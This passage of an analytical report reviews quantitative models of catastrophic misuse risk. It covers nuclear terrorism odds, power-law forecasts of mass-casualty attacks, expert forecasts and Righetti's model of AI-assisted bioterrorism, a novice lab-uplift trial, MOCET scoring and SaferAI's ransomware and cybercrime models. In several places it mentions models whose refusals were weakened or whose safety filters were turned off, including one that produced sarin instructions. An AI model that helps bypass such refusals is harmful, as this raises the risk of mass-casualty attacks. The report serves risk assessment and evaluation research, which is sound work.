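Bunn also uses the model to estimate what a policy would achieve. In one example, better security halves the chance of theft and makes black-market purchases 40% less likely to succeed. He assumes groups would then try a fifth less often, and the ten-year risk falls to 14%. In another example, he calculates that removing a fifth of the groups and cutting the others' chance of success by 40% would reduce the ten-year risk to 9.4%. However, he mistakenly applies the 40% cut to the annual risk of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% chance of success per attempt,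 and the correct figure is about 15%.

Mueller lists 20 barriers that terrorists would have to overcome to set off a nuclear bomb, including finding poorly guarded uranium, corrupting insiders who will stay loyal to the plot, building the bomb without a test and smuggling it into the target country. If they had a 50% chance at each barrier, which Mueller considers generous, fewer than one in a million attempts would succeed. If they had a one-in-three chance at each, about one in 3.5 billion would succeed. At the 50% rate, 100 attempts would have only about a one-in-10,000 chance of producing an explosion.

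These figures depend heavily on how finely Mueller divides the task. He says that one of his barriers, getting real and adequate uranium that is not part of a police sting, could count as three. If the chance of overcoming each barrier is 50%, counting that one as three would cut the estimated chance of success to a quarter, even though the task is the same. The barriers are also not fully independent, because a group disciplined enough to keep one set of conspirators loyal is more likely to keep the next set loyal too. Mueller accepts some overlap but answers that even a thousandfold correction to his odds of one in 3.5 billion would leave them at one in 3.5 million.

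Bunn's estimate of the chance that an attempt succeeds is almost 60,000 times Mueller's more generous estimate. If an attempt had 20 equally difficult steps, Bunn's 5.6% would require an 87% chance of success at each step, compared with Mueller's 50%. Neither had data that could show whose estimate was closer to the truth. Bunn's figures imply about a 50% chance that the 20 years since 2006 would pass without an explosion, and Mueller's imply near certainty, so the absence of an explosion favours Mueller by only 2 to 1.

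### Counting the steps before an attack

The steps that precede an attack happen more often than attacks, so they can test part of a forecast much sooner. Bunn's estimate of 0.6 attempts a year implies six in a decade. Suppose a sceptic expects only one, and a complete count finds one. If attempts occur independently at a steady rate, that result is about 25 times as likely under the sceptic's forecast as under Bunn's.

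A complete count of attempts is difficult to get. Bunn's rate implies nine attempts in the previous 15 years, but he knew of only three to six and assumed that others had gone undetected. If there were no others, each group made an attempt in 10% to 20% of years, and the ten-year risk falls to between 11% and 21%. The insurers' counts of plots, which are based on court convictions, also leave out any that went undetected.

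Records of seized nuclear material also bear on the chance of success. By 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency had listed 18 confirmed seizures of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which shows that thieves could obtain it. But none of the cases Bunn knew about seems to have involved a real buyer. He took this as a sign that buyers and sellers struggle to find each other, but noted that the police may never catch the competent ones.

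### Predicting large attacks from smaller ones

Records of smaller attacks offer another way to estimate the chance of a very large one. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. The number of deaths per attack has a heavy-tailed distribution, which means that very large attacks are rare but far more common than a bell curve would suggest. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, a power law fits the data well:

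Probability of exactly x deaths ∝ x^(−2.4)

Under this rule, attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 25 times rarer. Clauset and Woodard removed 9/11 from the data, drew 10,000 random resamples of the remaining attacks and fitted a curve to each. They calculated the chance of at least one attack killing 2,749 or more people, the toll they used for New York. In one version, each deadly attack had a 0.000027 chance of being that large. Multiplying this by 13,274 attacks gives 0.36 expected events, or about a 30% chance of at least one.

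Other curves fitted the data about as well, but their estimates ranged from 11% to 35%, and the uncertainty interval around the highest ran from 18% to 67%. Even at 11%, an attack as deadly as 9/11 was not an outlier by the standards of the previous 40 years.

For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 4–12% chance of another attack the size of 9/11 if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% if there were 2,000 and 64–94% if there were 10,000. None occurred, but a single decade is weak evidence of whether the forecast was accurate. The forecast also depends on the annual number of deadly attacks, which the method doesn't predict. That number rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

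The distribution of deaths was much steadier. The share of attacks that killed at least ten people stayed around 8% during that rise, and the power law still held after suicide bombing spread. This supports using small attacks to predict large ones, but only as long as the same kinds of attack continue. The method assumes that future death tolls will come from the same distribution as past ones, and that attacks are independent of each other. *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013) records that other statisticians questioned the assumption of independence.

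A new technology can make past attacks a poor guide to future risk. Explosives, fire and firearms account for most of the estimated risk, because chemical and biological attacks of every size have been rare. If an AI system enabled more people to make a pandemic virus, the fitted curve would change only after attacks had taken place. Clauset and Woodard also leave out who the attackers are and what they can do, so an analyst cannot raise the skill of one group and recalculate the risk.

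### Forecasts of AI and epidemics

Experts can at least consider a technology that nobody has yet misused. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without conditions and then assuming various AI capabilities and safeguards.

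| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The experts expected three safeguards together to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk: keeping model weights private, protecting models against attempts to bypass their refusals, and legally requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. At the minimum toll of 100,000 deaths, the rise in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% would add 1,200 expected deaths a year. But the experts gave the risk as a single number, so the medians don't show how many attackers they assumed or how often they expected attempts to succeed.

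Most respondents thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so when the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested it in April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of about 1.5%. But forecasters who see AI pass a test years early may decide that the test matters less than they had thought.

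A follow-up suggests that something like this happened. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the test. The question about 2028 was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, and it explicitly covered accidents. The median was still 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Similar medians can hide this much disagreement. The 11 reviewers of *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a 2025 study of lone attackers, also gave medians similar to the study's own, but with high uncertainty.

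Parry and colleagues also asked for a forecast of the results of the laboratory trial of 153 novices mentioned earlier, which they could check within months. The table gives the predicted and actual shares of participants who completed all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
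| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, although the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain. Experts underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in the laboratory, so shifting all their forecasts up or down would not correct them.

After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimate from the 15 people who had predicted the trial best fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The range of answers also narrowed, but that may not mean they became more accurate, because the forecasters had seen one another's estimates by then.

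The forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk would change to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They expected 7% to succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, and both forecasts can be checked with an eight-week trial. Estimating how likely laboratory success is to lead to an outbreak would still require judgement, because ten years without an outbreak would be only 1.1 times as likely if the annual risk were 0.3% as if it were 1.5%.

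## A 2025 estimate of AI-assisted lone-wolf bioterrorism

In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, tries to work out step by step how success in a laboratory might lead to deaths. His model covers only "lone wolf" attackers, meaning one person or a group of up to five who take no orders from a terrorist organisation or a state. The only harm it covers is an epidemic that they start on purpose with an engineered virus and that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least capable today, which leaves more room for AI to help them. States, well-funded groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person would need separate models.

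### Three groups and six parameters

Righetti sorts potential attackers by education and multiplies six numbers for each group:

Expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Laboratory success is the share of people who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered. Operational success is the share of those people who would also get past the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police. Intent is the share who would spend at least a month on such an attempt in a given year.

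Righetti compares today's baseline with an AI scenario in which AI has passed two tests. In one, a randomised trial shows that AI raises the share of science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) graduates who can complete the laboratory work by 10 percentage points. In the other, security experts rate attack plans that graduates wrote with AI as "satisfactory". The scenario includes no new safeguards. Arrows in the table mark the values that change.

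| Parameter | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Intent, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

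Righetti gave each input a range and ran 100,000 Monte Carlo simulations. The table shows the medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Output | Baseline | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make and release a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

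The numbers of people are the best-supported inputs to the estimate. American universities award about 2,600 relevant biology doctorates a year. Righetti counted 16 years' worth of graduates, after allowing for outdated skills, took the 60% who could afford an attempt, and multiplied by 3.5 to include the rest of the world, which gives about 87,000 people. He settled on 150,000 after comparing several sources, some of them private.

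Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. The figures Righetti considered for STEM graduates ranged from 0.02% to 5%. The success rate depends heavily on how long people keep trying. He assumes that about half drop out with each doubling of the time required, so only a quarter of those who last three months would last a year. The forecasters he surveyed expected most of the graduates' successes to come from people who persist for at least a year. To raise the overall rate much, AI would have to help people who now give up after three to six months.

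### Multiplying the table by hand

Righetti's summary table mislabels the operational success rate as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". When he derives the parameter, he calls it a success rate, puts it at 65% for PhDs and 26% for the other two groups, and multiplies by these figures to find how many people could succeed. Read as the table labels them, the figures would mean that the authorities stop PhDs more than twice as often as other graduates. The detailed discussion in his second appendix, headed "Operational Success", also treats the parameter as a success rate, although an overview table in that appendix repeats the wrong label.

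The arithmetic supports the same conclusion. On the success reading, the baseline includes 150,000 × 20% × 67% = 20,100 capable PhDs. At 0.3 attempts per million, they account for a 0.6% chance of a release each year. The 66,000 capable STEM graduates add 0.2% and the 66,000 capable others add 0.07%, for a total of 0.87%. A fifth of that is 0.17%.

| Calculation | Baseline | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
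| Published median | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Row read as the share who get through | 0.17% | 1.4% |
| The same, with 26% in place of 33% | 0.16% | 1.1% |
| Row read as the share caught or stopped | 0.17% | 2.4% |

The two readings give clearly different results in the AI scenario but nearly the same result in the baseline, because there the literal reading halves the risk from PhDs and doubles the risk from everyone else. The 26% comes from Righetti's more detailed tables and fits his results best. His text also mentions 50%, which would give 2.0% in the AI scenario.

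Rounding explains only part of the remaining gap. The published figures are medians, and multiplying typical values doesn't usually give the median of a simulation when some inputs are heavily skewed. The number of deaths is the clearest example. Multiplying by hand gives about 4,300 deaths a year in the baseline and 34,000 in the AI scenario, more than twice the published figures, because the 2.5 million deaths per epidemic used in the calculation is an average. Righetti uses a curve on which 90% of epidemics kill between 100,000 and 10 million people. Half kill fewer than about 1 million, but a few very large ones pull up the average. Using 1 million instead of 2.5 million gives 1,700 and 14,000 deaths, close to the published medians.

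The "expected deaths" of 2,000 and 14,000 are medians, so they are lower than expected harm, which is an average. If the simulated results follow the same kind of skewed distribution as the inputs, the published ranges imply averages about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000. These averages are reconstructed from the ranges, but for results this skewed, the average is certain to be higher than the median.

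### Where the added risk comes from

PhDs make up fewer than one in 1,000 people in the model but account for about 70% of the risk in the baseline. In the AI scenario, their share of the risk falls to 18%, and STEM graduates account for 63%. The next table shows the result of the hand calculation after each of Righetti's successive changes.

| Changes made so far | Annual chance of an epidemic |
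|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.57% |
| PhDs' and others' laboratory success rises too | 0.81% |
| Intent doubles among STEM graduates and others | 1.4% |

A trial that met the 10-point threshold would directly support only the rise to 0.57%. The rest of the estimated increase depends on assumptions about people the trial did not test and how many of them would want to attack. Righetti assumed that intent would double because people who know that AI has improved their chances may be more willing to try. Without that doubling, nearly half of the added risk would disappear. Letting intent change improves on the 2006 government assessment, which kept attackers' choices fixed when their options changed, but the factor of two is a guess.

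Operational success doesn't change in the estimate, even though the scenario includes help with planning, because Righetti assumes that two effects cancel out. AI makes the practical obstacles easier to overcome, but it also lets less exceptional people through the laboratory stage, who would be worse at overcoming them.

Capability and intent matter most in combination. In Righetti's simulations, the median stays below 10,000 deaths a year if STEM graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if their intent rises to one per million. If both rise, the median exceeds 100,000. In another scenario, AI helps to identify a more dangerous virus, which increases both the chance of an epidemic and its size. The median in that scenario is 52,000 deaths a year.

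### How many people would try

No one has a count of people who have tried to start an epidemic, so Righetti looked for comparable behaviour. One database lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins. At least half of those whose education was known had a degree. Dividing six or seven cases by 21 million graduates over 30 years gives about 0.01 cases per million graduates a year. Many of these people would not have wanted an epidemic, and many other plots probably went unrecorded. He assumes these two errors roughly cancel.

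Another researcher, Rose Hadshar, reviewed past cases to judge which attackers might have tried to cause an epidemic if the technology had been available. Her count implies about 0.002 per million. The only strong case was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Righetti's definition of a lone wolf excludes it, because more than five of its members worked on weapons. Most of Hadshar's weaker cases were also organisations, so they provide little evidence of how often individuals would try.

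Righetti then judged epidemic terrorism to be at least ten times rarer than mass shootings, serial killing or pilots deliberately crashing airliners, and about as common as plots to assassinate an American president. In his appendix, he counts 32 such plots since the Second World War and calculates a rate of one per 400 million adults a year, or 0.0025 per million. In the main text, he misstates this rate as 32 per 400 million, about 0.1 per million.

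As a check, Righetti estimated in the appendix how many Americans hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or extreme environmental beliefs that might justify an epidemic, and how often people with other extreme beliefs turn to violence. Combined with the comparable crimes, these estimates put intent at one person in a billion a year, or 0.001 per million, with a range from 0.0002 to 0.02. The main model uses 0.03 per million for STEM graduates, which is 30 times the central estimate and above the range. If intent among STEM graduates and others were 30 times lower, the hand calculation would give an annual risk of 0.12% in the baseline and 0.28% with AI. AI would still more than double the risk, but would add about 0.16 percentage points instead of 1.2.

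Multiplying the model's rates of intent by the number of people in each group gives about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, or nearly 80 in 30 years, even without AI. The database has only 13 cases involving biological agents other than toxins over a similar period, so if the model is right, most attempts are missing from the public record. That is possible, since some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year in the United States intend to use the poison ricin, over 30 times the rate of public incidents. Intelligence agencies could check the estimated number of attempts much better than outside researchers can.

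Righetti uses a rate of attempts for PhDs that is ten times the rate for STEM graduates. He argues that PhDs are more aware of the possibility and more likely to try because they are more likely to succeed. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was an anthrax researcher. But at 0.3 attempts per million people a year, a group of 150,000 would make one attempt every 22 years, which is too rare for the rate to be estimated from past cases.

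Righetti says PhDs' intent and the size of the worst epidemics are the main sources of uncertainty in the baseline. His ranges for both are 100-fold, compared with tenfold for the number of PhDs and for their laboratory success, and fourfold for the chance that a release causes an epidemic. Deaths per epidemic don't affect the chance of an epidemic, so intent is the largest source of uncertainty in that estimate, and more laboratory trials would not narrow the range for intent.

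### What the reviewers changed

Six experts on biology, terrorism or related risks and five superforecasters put their own numbers into the model in March and April 2025. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on it. They read a draft of his reasoning before giving their estimates, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation. They could revise their estimates after seeing a summary of the group's answers.

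The superforecasters' range for STEM graduates' intent was about three times higher than Righetti's. Both groups of reviewers thought that people without a STEM degree would be less likely to overcome the operational obstacles. They also thought a release was more likely to cause an epidemic if the attacker had more training, whereas Righetti uses 20% for everyone. There was no consensus supporting the high rate for PhDs, since four reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised and two argued that they were more likely to.

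| | Annual chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% → 1.05% | 2,000 → 14,000 |
| Median of the six experts | 0.2% → 0.6% | 5,000 → 7,000 |
| Median of all 11 reviewers | 0.1% → 0.6% | 2,000 → 8,000 |

These totals are close by the standards of the subject, but Righetti's medians rise by 12,000 deaths a year with AI and the experts' by only 2,000. The second figure is rough, because the difference between two group medians may not match any one reviewer's opinion. The experts thought AI would raise the number of capable people to 350,000, about a third of Righetti's figure. One reviewer declined to raise intent in the AI scenario because it seemed "too speculative", and another did not believe AI could solve a lone attacker's technical problems. A third reviewer expected AI to have a stronger effect than other people did.

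### Laboratory success in a trial with novices

Righetti was also a senior author of *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the trial with 153 novices mentioned earlier. The participants, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks working alone in an equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. They were taught only safety and how to use AI. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

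AI did not significantly change the share of participants who completed the core tasks (four of 77 with AI and five of 76 without), but there were signs of a modest benefit. When Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, which they had specified in advance.

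The models of mid-2025 did not reach Righetti's threshold in this trial. Based on the numbers who finished, the 95% range for AI's effect on completion runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better, which excludes a gain of 10 points. If AI made laboratory success 1.4 times as likely for STEM graduates and others, and changed nothing else, the hand-calculated risk would rise from 0.17% to 0.20% a year, or to 0.26% at the top of the range. Both figures are below the 1.4% in the AI scenario.

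The trial doesn't directly measure how often attackers would succeed in the laboratory. Nearly 7% of the internet group finished, while Righetti assumes 1% for STEM graduates. But the trial's participants had a laboratory ready for them and most attended nearly every session, whereas he expects most attackers to give up early. His proposed test would also last three months, leave participants to obtain their own supplies, and give the comparison group AI models from 2023. A new trial with current models could produce a larger effect.

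Written tests would already have suggested a larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The 4.16-fold figure mentioned earlier comes from this result and is a ratio of odds. Assuming that laboratory success would rise in the same proportion as accuracy gives an estimated annual risk of 0.30% instead of 0.20%.

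### The sceptics' case on skill and intent

Sceptics argue that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from written instructions. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes two small early studies in which AI did not significantly improve people's plans for a biological attack. It adds that even a good plan is not enough without equipment, time and tacit knowledge. The laboratory trial partly supports the sceptics. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any other resource, and the AI users found AI less helpful as the weeks went on. On one task, the models often gave wrong answers that the novices could not use.

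Righetti replies that many accounts of tacit knowledge come from the 1980s and 1990s and the methods have become simpler since then. Pannu and colleagues also expect the barrier to fall as machines take over more laboratory work and AI learns to direct them. The trial also supports part of Righetti's reply, because nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks within eight weeks without a teacher. A lack of hands-on skill kept most of the novices from finishing, but even a small share of 20 million graduates is a large number of people.

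The other objection is that almost nobody wants to start an epidemic. Most terrorists want attention or political change, and bombs and guns are easier to use. A contagious disease would also kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State had their scientists work on weapons that don't spread from person to person. One of Righetti's reviewers pointed out that most people who have attempted bioterrorism were not trying to kill 10,000 people.

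Righetti answers that lone attackers may have fewer supporters to protect, and that some ideologies welcome mass death. Past behaviour may also be a poor guide if people avoided biological weapons because they were too difficult. Interest in a type of attack can rise quickly, as when jihadist attacks in Western countries went from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. On the other hand, COVID-19 showed the whole world what a virus can do, but it does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons. These arguments make a rate of zero hard to defend, but they don't help much in choosing between 0.001 and 0.03 per million.

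### Scoring an AI model's instructions automatically

Estimates like Righetti's take months and would need revising for each new AI model. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) proposes a method that software can repeat whenever a model comes out. The model is asked for instructions for making a weapon, and its answer is split into steps. The software estimates each step's chance of success by comparing the step's wording with material of known accuracy. Multiplying these chances gives the probability that the whole attempt works, and multiplying that by the average casualties in past attacks gives a score per attempt.

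Kim and Potluri tested a small open model whose refusals had been weakened. They estimated the chance of success with sarin at 0.82%. Past sarin attacks caused an average of 2,315 deaths and injuries, so the expected casualties were about 19 per attempt. They multiplied this by 30, the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017, to get 568 casualties a year.

That last step assumes that there are as many sarin attempts as mass murders, so it replaces the estimate of intent, the hardest part of Righetti's model, with a number for a different crime. The casualty average also seems to include attacks by governments, which have resources a lone attacker would not. The method further assumes that the attacker asks only once and can't check the answer, and it leaves out hands-on skill by assuming that an attacker with correct instructions will succeed.

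Kim and Potluri state that errors of about 10% in the steps' probabilities change the final score by only about 1%. This holds only if the errors cancel out. If the probability of every step in a 20-step plan were 10% too high, the score would be almost seven times too high. Two specialists with doctorates rated the same instructions and put the chance of success for anthrax at 16.5%, compared with the software's 1.18%. Kim and Potluri describe the scores as order-of-magnitude estimates and consider them more reliable for comparing safeguards. Comparing two versions of a model under the same assumptions doesn't require an accurate number of attackers, provided the change doesn't affect how many people try.

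## Nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime

Criminals attack computer networks every day, so models of AI-assisted cybercrime can draw on records of attackers and losses that bioterrorism models mostly lack. In December 2025 SaferAI published nine such models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the general method that Murray and colleagues describe in a companion paper. Each model estimates the average yearly loss in dollars from one kind of attack, first without AI and then with AI systems of different ability.

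### Choosing the scenarios

The SaferAI researchers defined each scenario by its actor, target and method. They took the actors from RAND's five levels and worked out the methods with four cybersecurity experts.

| Level | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Emails that redirect invoice payments | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion using bought passwords | Clinics, law firms, schools |
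| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Small and medium-sized firms |
| OC3 | Flooding a network with traffic until it fails | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Small and medium-sized firms |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large firms |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Electricity supplier with about 500,000 customers |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Electricity supplier with 7 to 9 million customers |
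| OC5 | Espionage | Large weapons contractor |

The researchers favoured attacks that were already common and kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The nine models are therefore not a representative sample of cybercrime, and a finding that AI raises the risk in most of them partly reflects this selection.

They also left out attacks they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs sabotaging a power grid. AI might one day make such attacks possible, but the result would be hard to estimate with this method, which multiplies each baseline factor by the change AI causes. If the baseline number of attackers is zero, multiplying it still gives zero.

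### From test scores to losses

Each model uses the four-factor formula for expected harm, with losses in dollars. For the chance of success, the researchers divided attacks into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics. They kept only the stages whose failure would stop the attack. If s_i means success at stage i and B is the AI's score on a test, the formula is:

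P(attack succeeds) = Π P(s_i | s_{i−1}, B)

Each stage's probability assumes that the previous stage succeeded. At some stages, attackers have a choice of methods. If two independent methods each work 40% of the time, an attacker who can try both succeeds 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an attacker who can try only one.

The scores come from two tests. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Experts estimate each factor assuming that attackers have unrestricted use of an AI system that can solve every task up to a given difficulty. The main results are for the best AI of late 2025 and for a hypothetical system that solves every task in both tests.

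The researchers used a rough method to convert a score into a level of difficulty. The best system on BountyBench had found five flaws, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47, with 1st being the easiest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would take the total past 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

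Some of the links between tests and factors are weak too. Neither test measures skill at writing deceptive emails or negotiating a ransom. The researchers linked ransom size to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but they doubt the two are closely related.

To combine the estimates, they fitted a curve to each expert's most likely value and range for every factor, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves. An expert who is pessimistic about everything therefore produces consistently high totals. Mixing experts within a run would partly cancel out that pessimism.

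### Ransomware against smaller firms

The researchers put only one of the nine scenarios to a panel of human experts. In it, a group of about ten criminals attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The group gets in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies the firm's data, encrypts its files and demands money. The baseline is the $102 million a year mentioned earlier, from 10 groups making 200 attempts each.

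The figure of 10 groups comes from a chain of assumptions. The researchers started with about 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks using ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person groups, 40% of the groups attacked firms of this size, 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and 29% of those got in through software flaws. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to 10, with a range of 1 to 40. Multiplying the shares assumes they are unrelated, but experienced groups may be more likely both to steal and to encrypt data.

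They compared three estimates of how many attacks a ten-person group attempts in a year. The group has enough working time for about 150. Past victim counts implied 350, and a group that wanted one paid ransom a month would need 400. They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. But the estimates of 350 and 400 assume that 10% of attacks succeed, and with the model's own rate of 6.4% they would be about 550 and 625. The 350 also assumes three or four successes a year for each person in the group. Some of the evidence for that rate is the number of victims per affiliate, and elsewhere the model treats an affiliate as a whole group. If an affiliate is a whole group, the same records would imply only 35 attempts at the 10% success rate.

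Independent data on ransom payments give some support to the estimate of 200 attempts. With that many, each group would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member. If all of the roughly 3,000 people the researchers believe to be affiliates collected as much, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted $813 million in 2024. With 35 attempts the total would be little more than $100 million, and with 625 it would be almost $1.9 billion. This comparison depends on the figure of 3,000 affiliates, which is a guess.

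The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of success at nine stages, including getting into the network (60%), running the attackers' code (50%) and encrypting the files (80%). Statistics on individual stages are rare, so these probabilities are mostly judgements, which one cybersecurity expert reviewed. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000 on average, of which $650,000 is for recovery and $165,000 is for the ransom (an average demand of $550,000 multiplied by a 30% chance that the victim pays).

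### Where the added harm comes from

The published values for this scenario with AI assistance come from language models used in place of experts. The table shows the most likely value of each factor and the product of those values, calculated by hand. Four stages stay at their baseline values because the researchers did not ask for new estimates where the chance of success was already 85% or more.

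| | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Loss per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Loss per year | $104 million | $246 million | $555 million |

SaferAI divides the increase among the factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. When the factors multiply, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. This method gives the following shares for the factors in the table.

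| Source of the increase | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both tests |
|---|---|---|
| More groups | 21% | 34% |
| More attempts | 8% | 13% |
| Higher success | 57% | 44% |
| Larger losses | 13% | 9% |

These shares are a reconstruction. SaferAI's own calculation uses the averages of the simulated values, which can differ a good deal from the most likely values.

The same difference makes SaferAI's totals easy to misread. Its simulation gives $103 million as the most likely yearly loss with the AI of late 2025, almost the same as the simple baseline of $102 million. This match doesn't show that AI adds nothing, because the two figures are calculated differently. The $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, in which 90% of results lie between $9 million and $1.7 billion, while the baseline simply multiplies typical values together.

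### Nine experts and five simulated ones

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the ransomware study, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty, then discussed them with the others and answered again. The exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

The experts discussed limits that a hacking test would not reveal. Some argued that the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is gaining criminals' trust. LockBit, once the largest ransomware service, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that new groups could use old ransomware code without joining a service. The experts also disagreed about whether groups would want to attack more often, since more attacks attract more police attention.

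For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to answer as five specialists, such as a network defender or a malware analyst. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values. To test this substitution, the researchers also ran the model on the ransomware scenario.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the size of the losses, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If the simulated experts put groups, attempts and losses each at 40% of the human figure, their total would be 6% of the humans' total. In the full model, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. With human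 estimates, extra attackers, extra attempts and larger losses would also account for more of the increase than they do in the table above.

The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this may only be because all five were versions of one model. They sometimes estimated that an AI system able to solve a harder task would help attackers less, although they were told that it could also solve all the easier ones. The humans also made mistakes. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

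Nobody knows whether the human or simulated experts were closer to the truth, because neither group's estimates have been checked against real losses. But SaferAI's case for using simulated experts in eight scenarios rests on a comparison in one, where they matched the humans only on probabilities. The simulated experts are weakest as substitutes when estimating the numbers of attackers and attempts, which capability tests already leave out.

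### Results across the nine models

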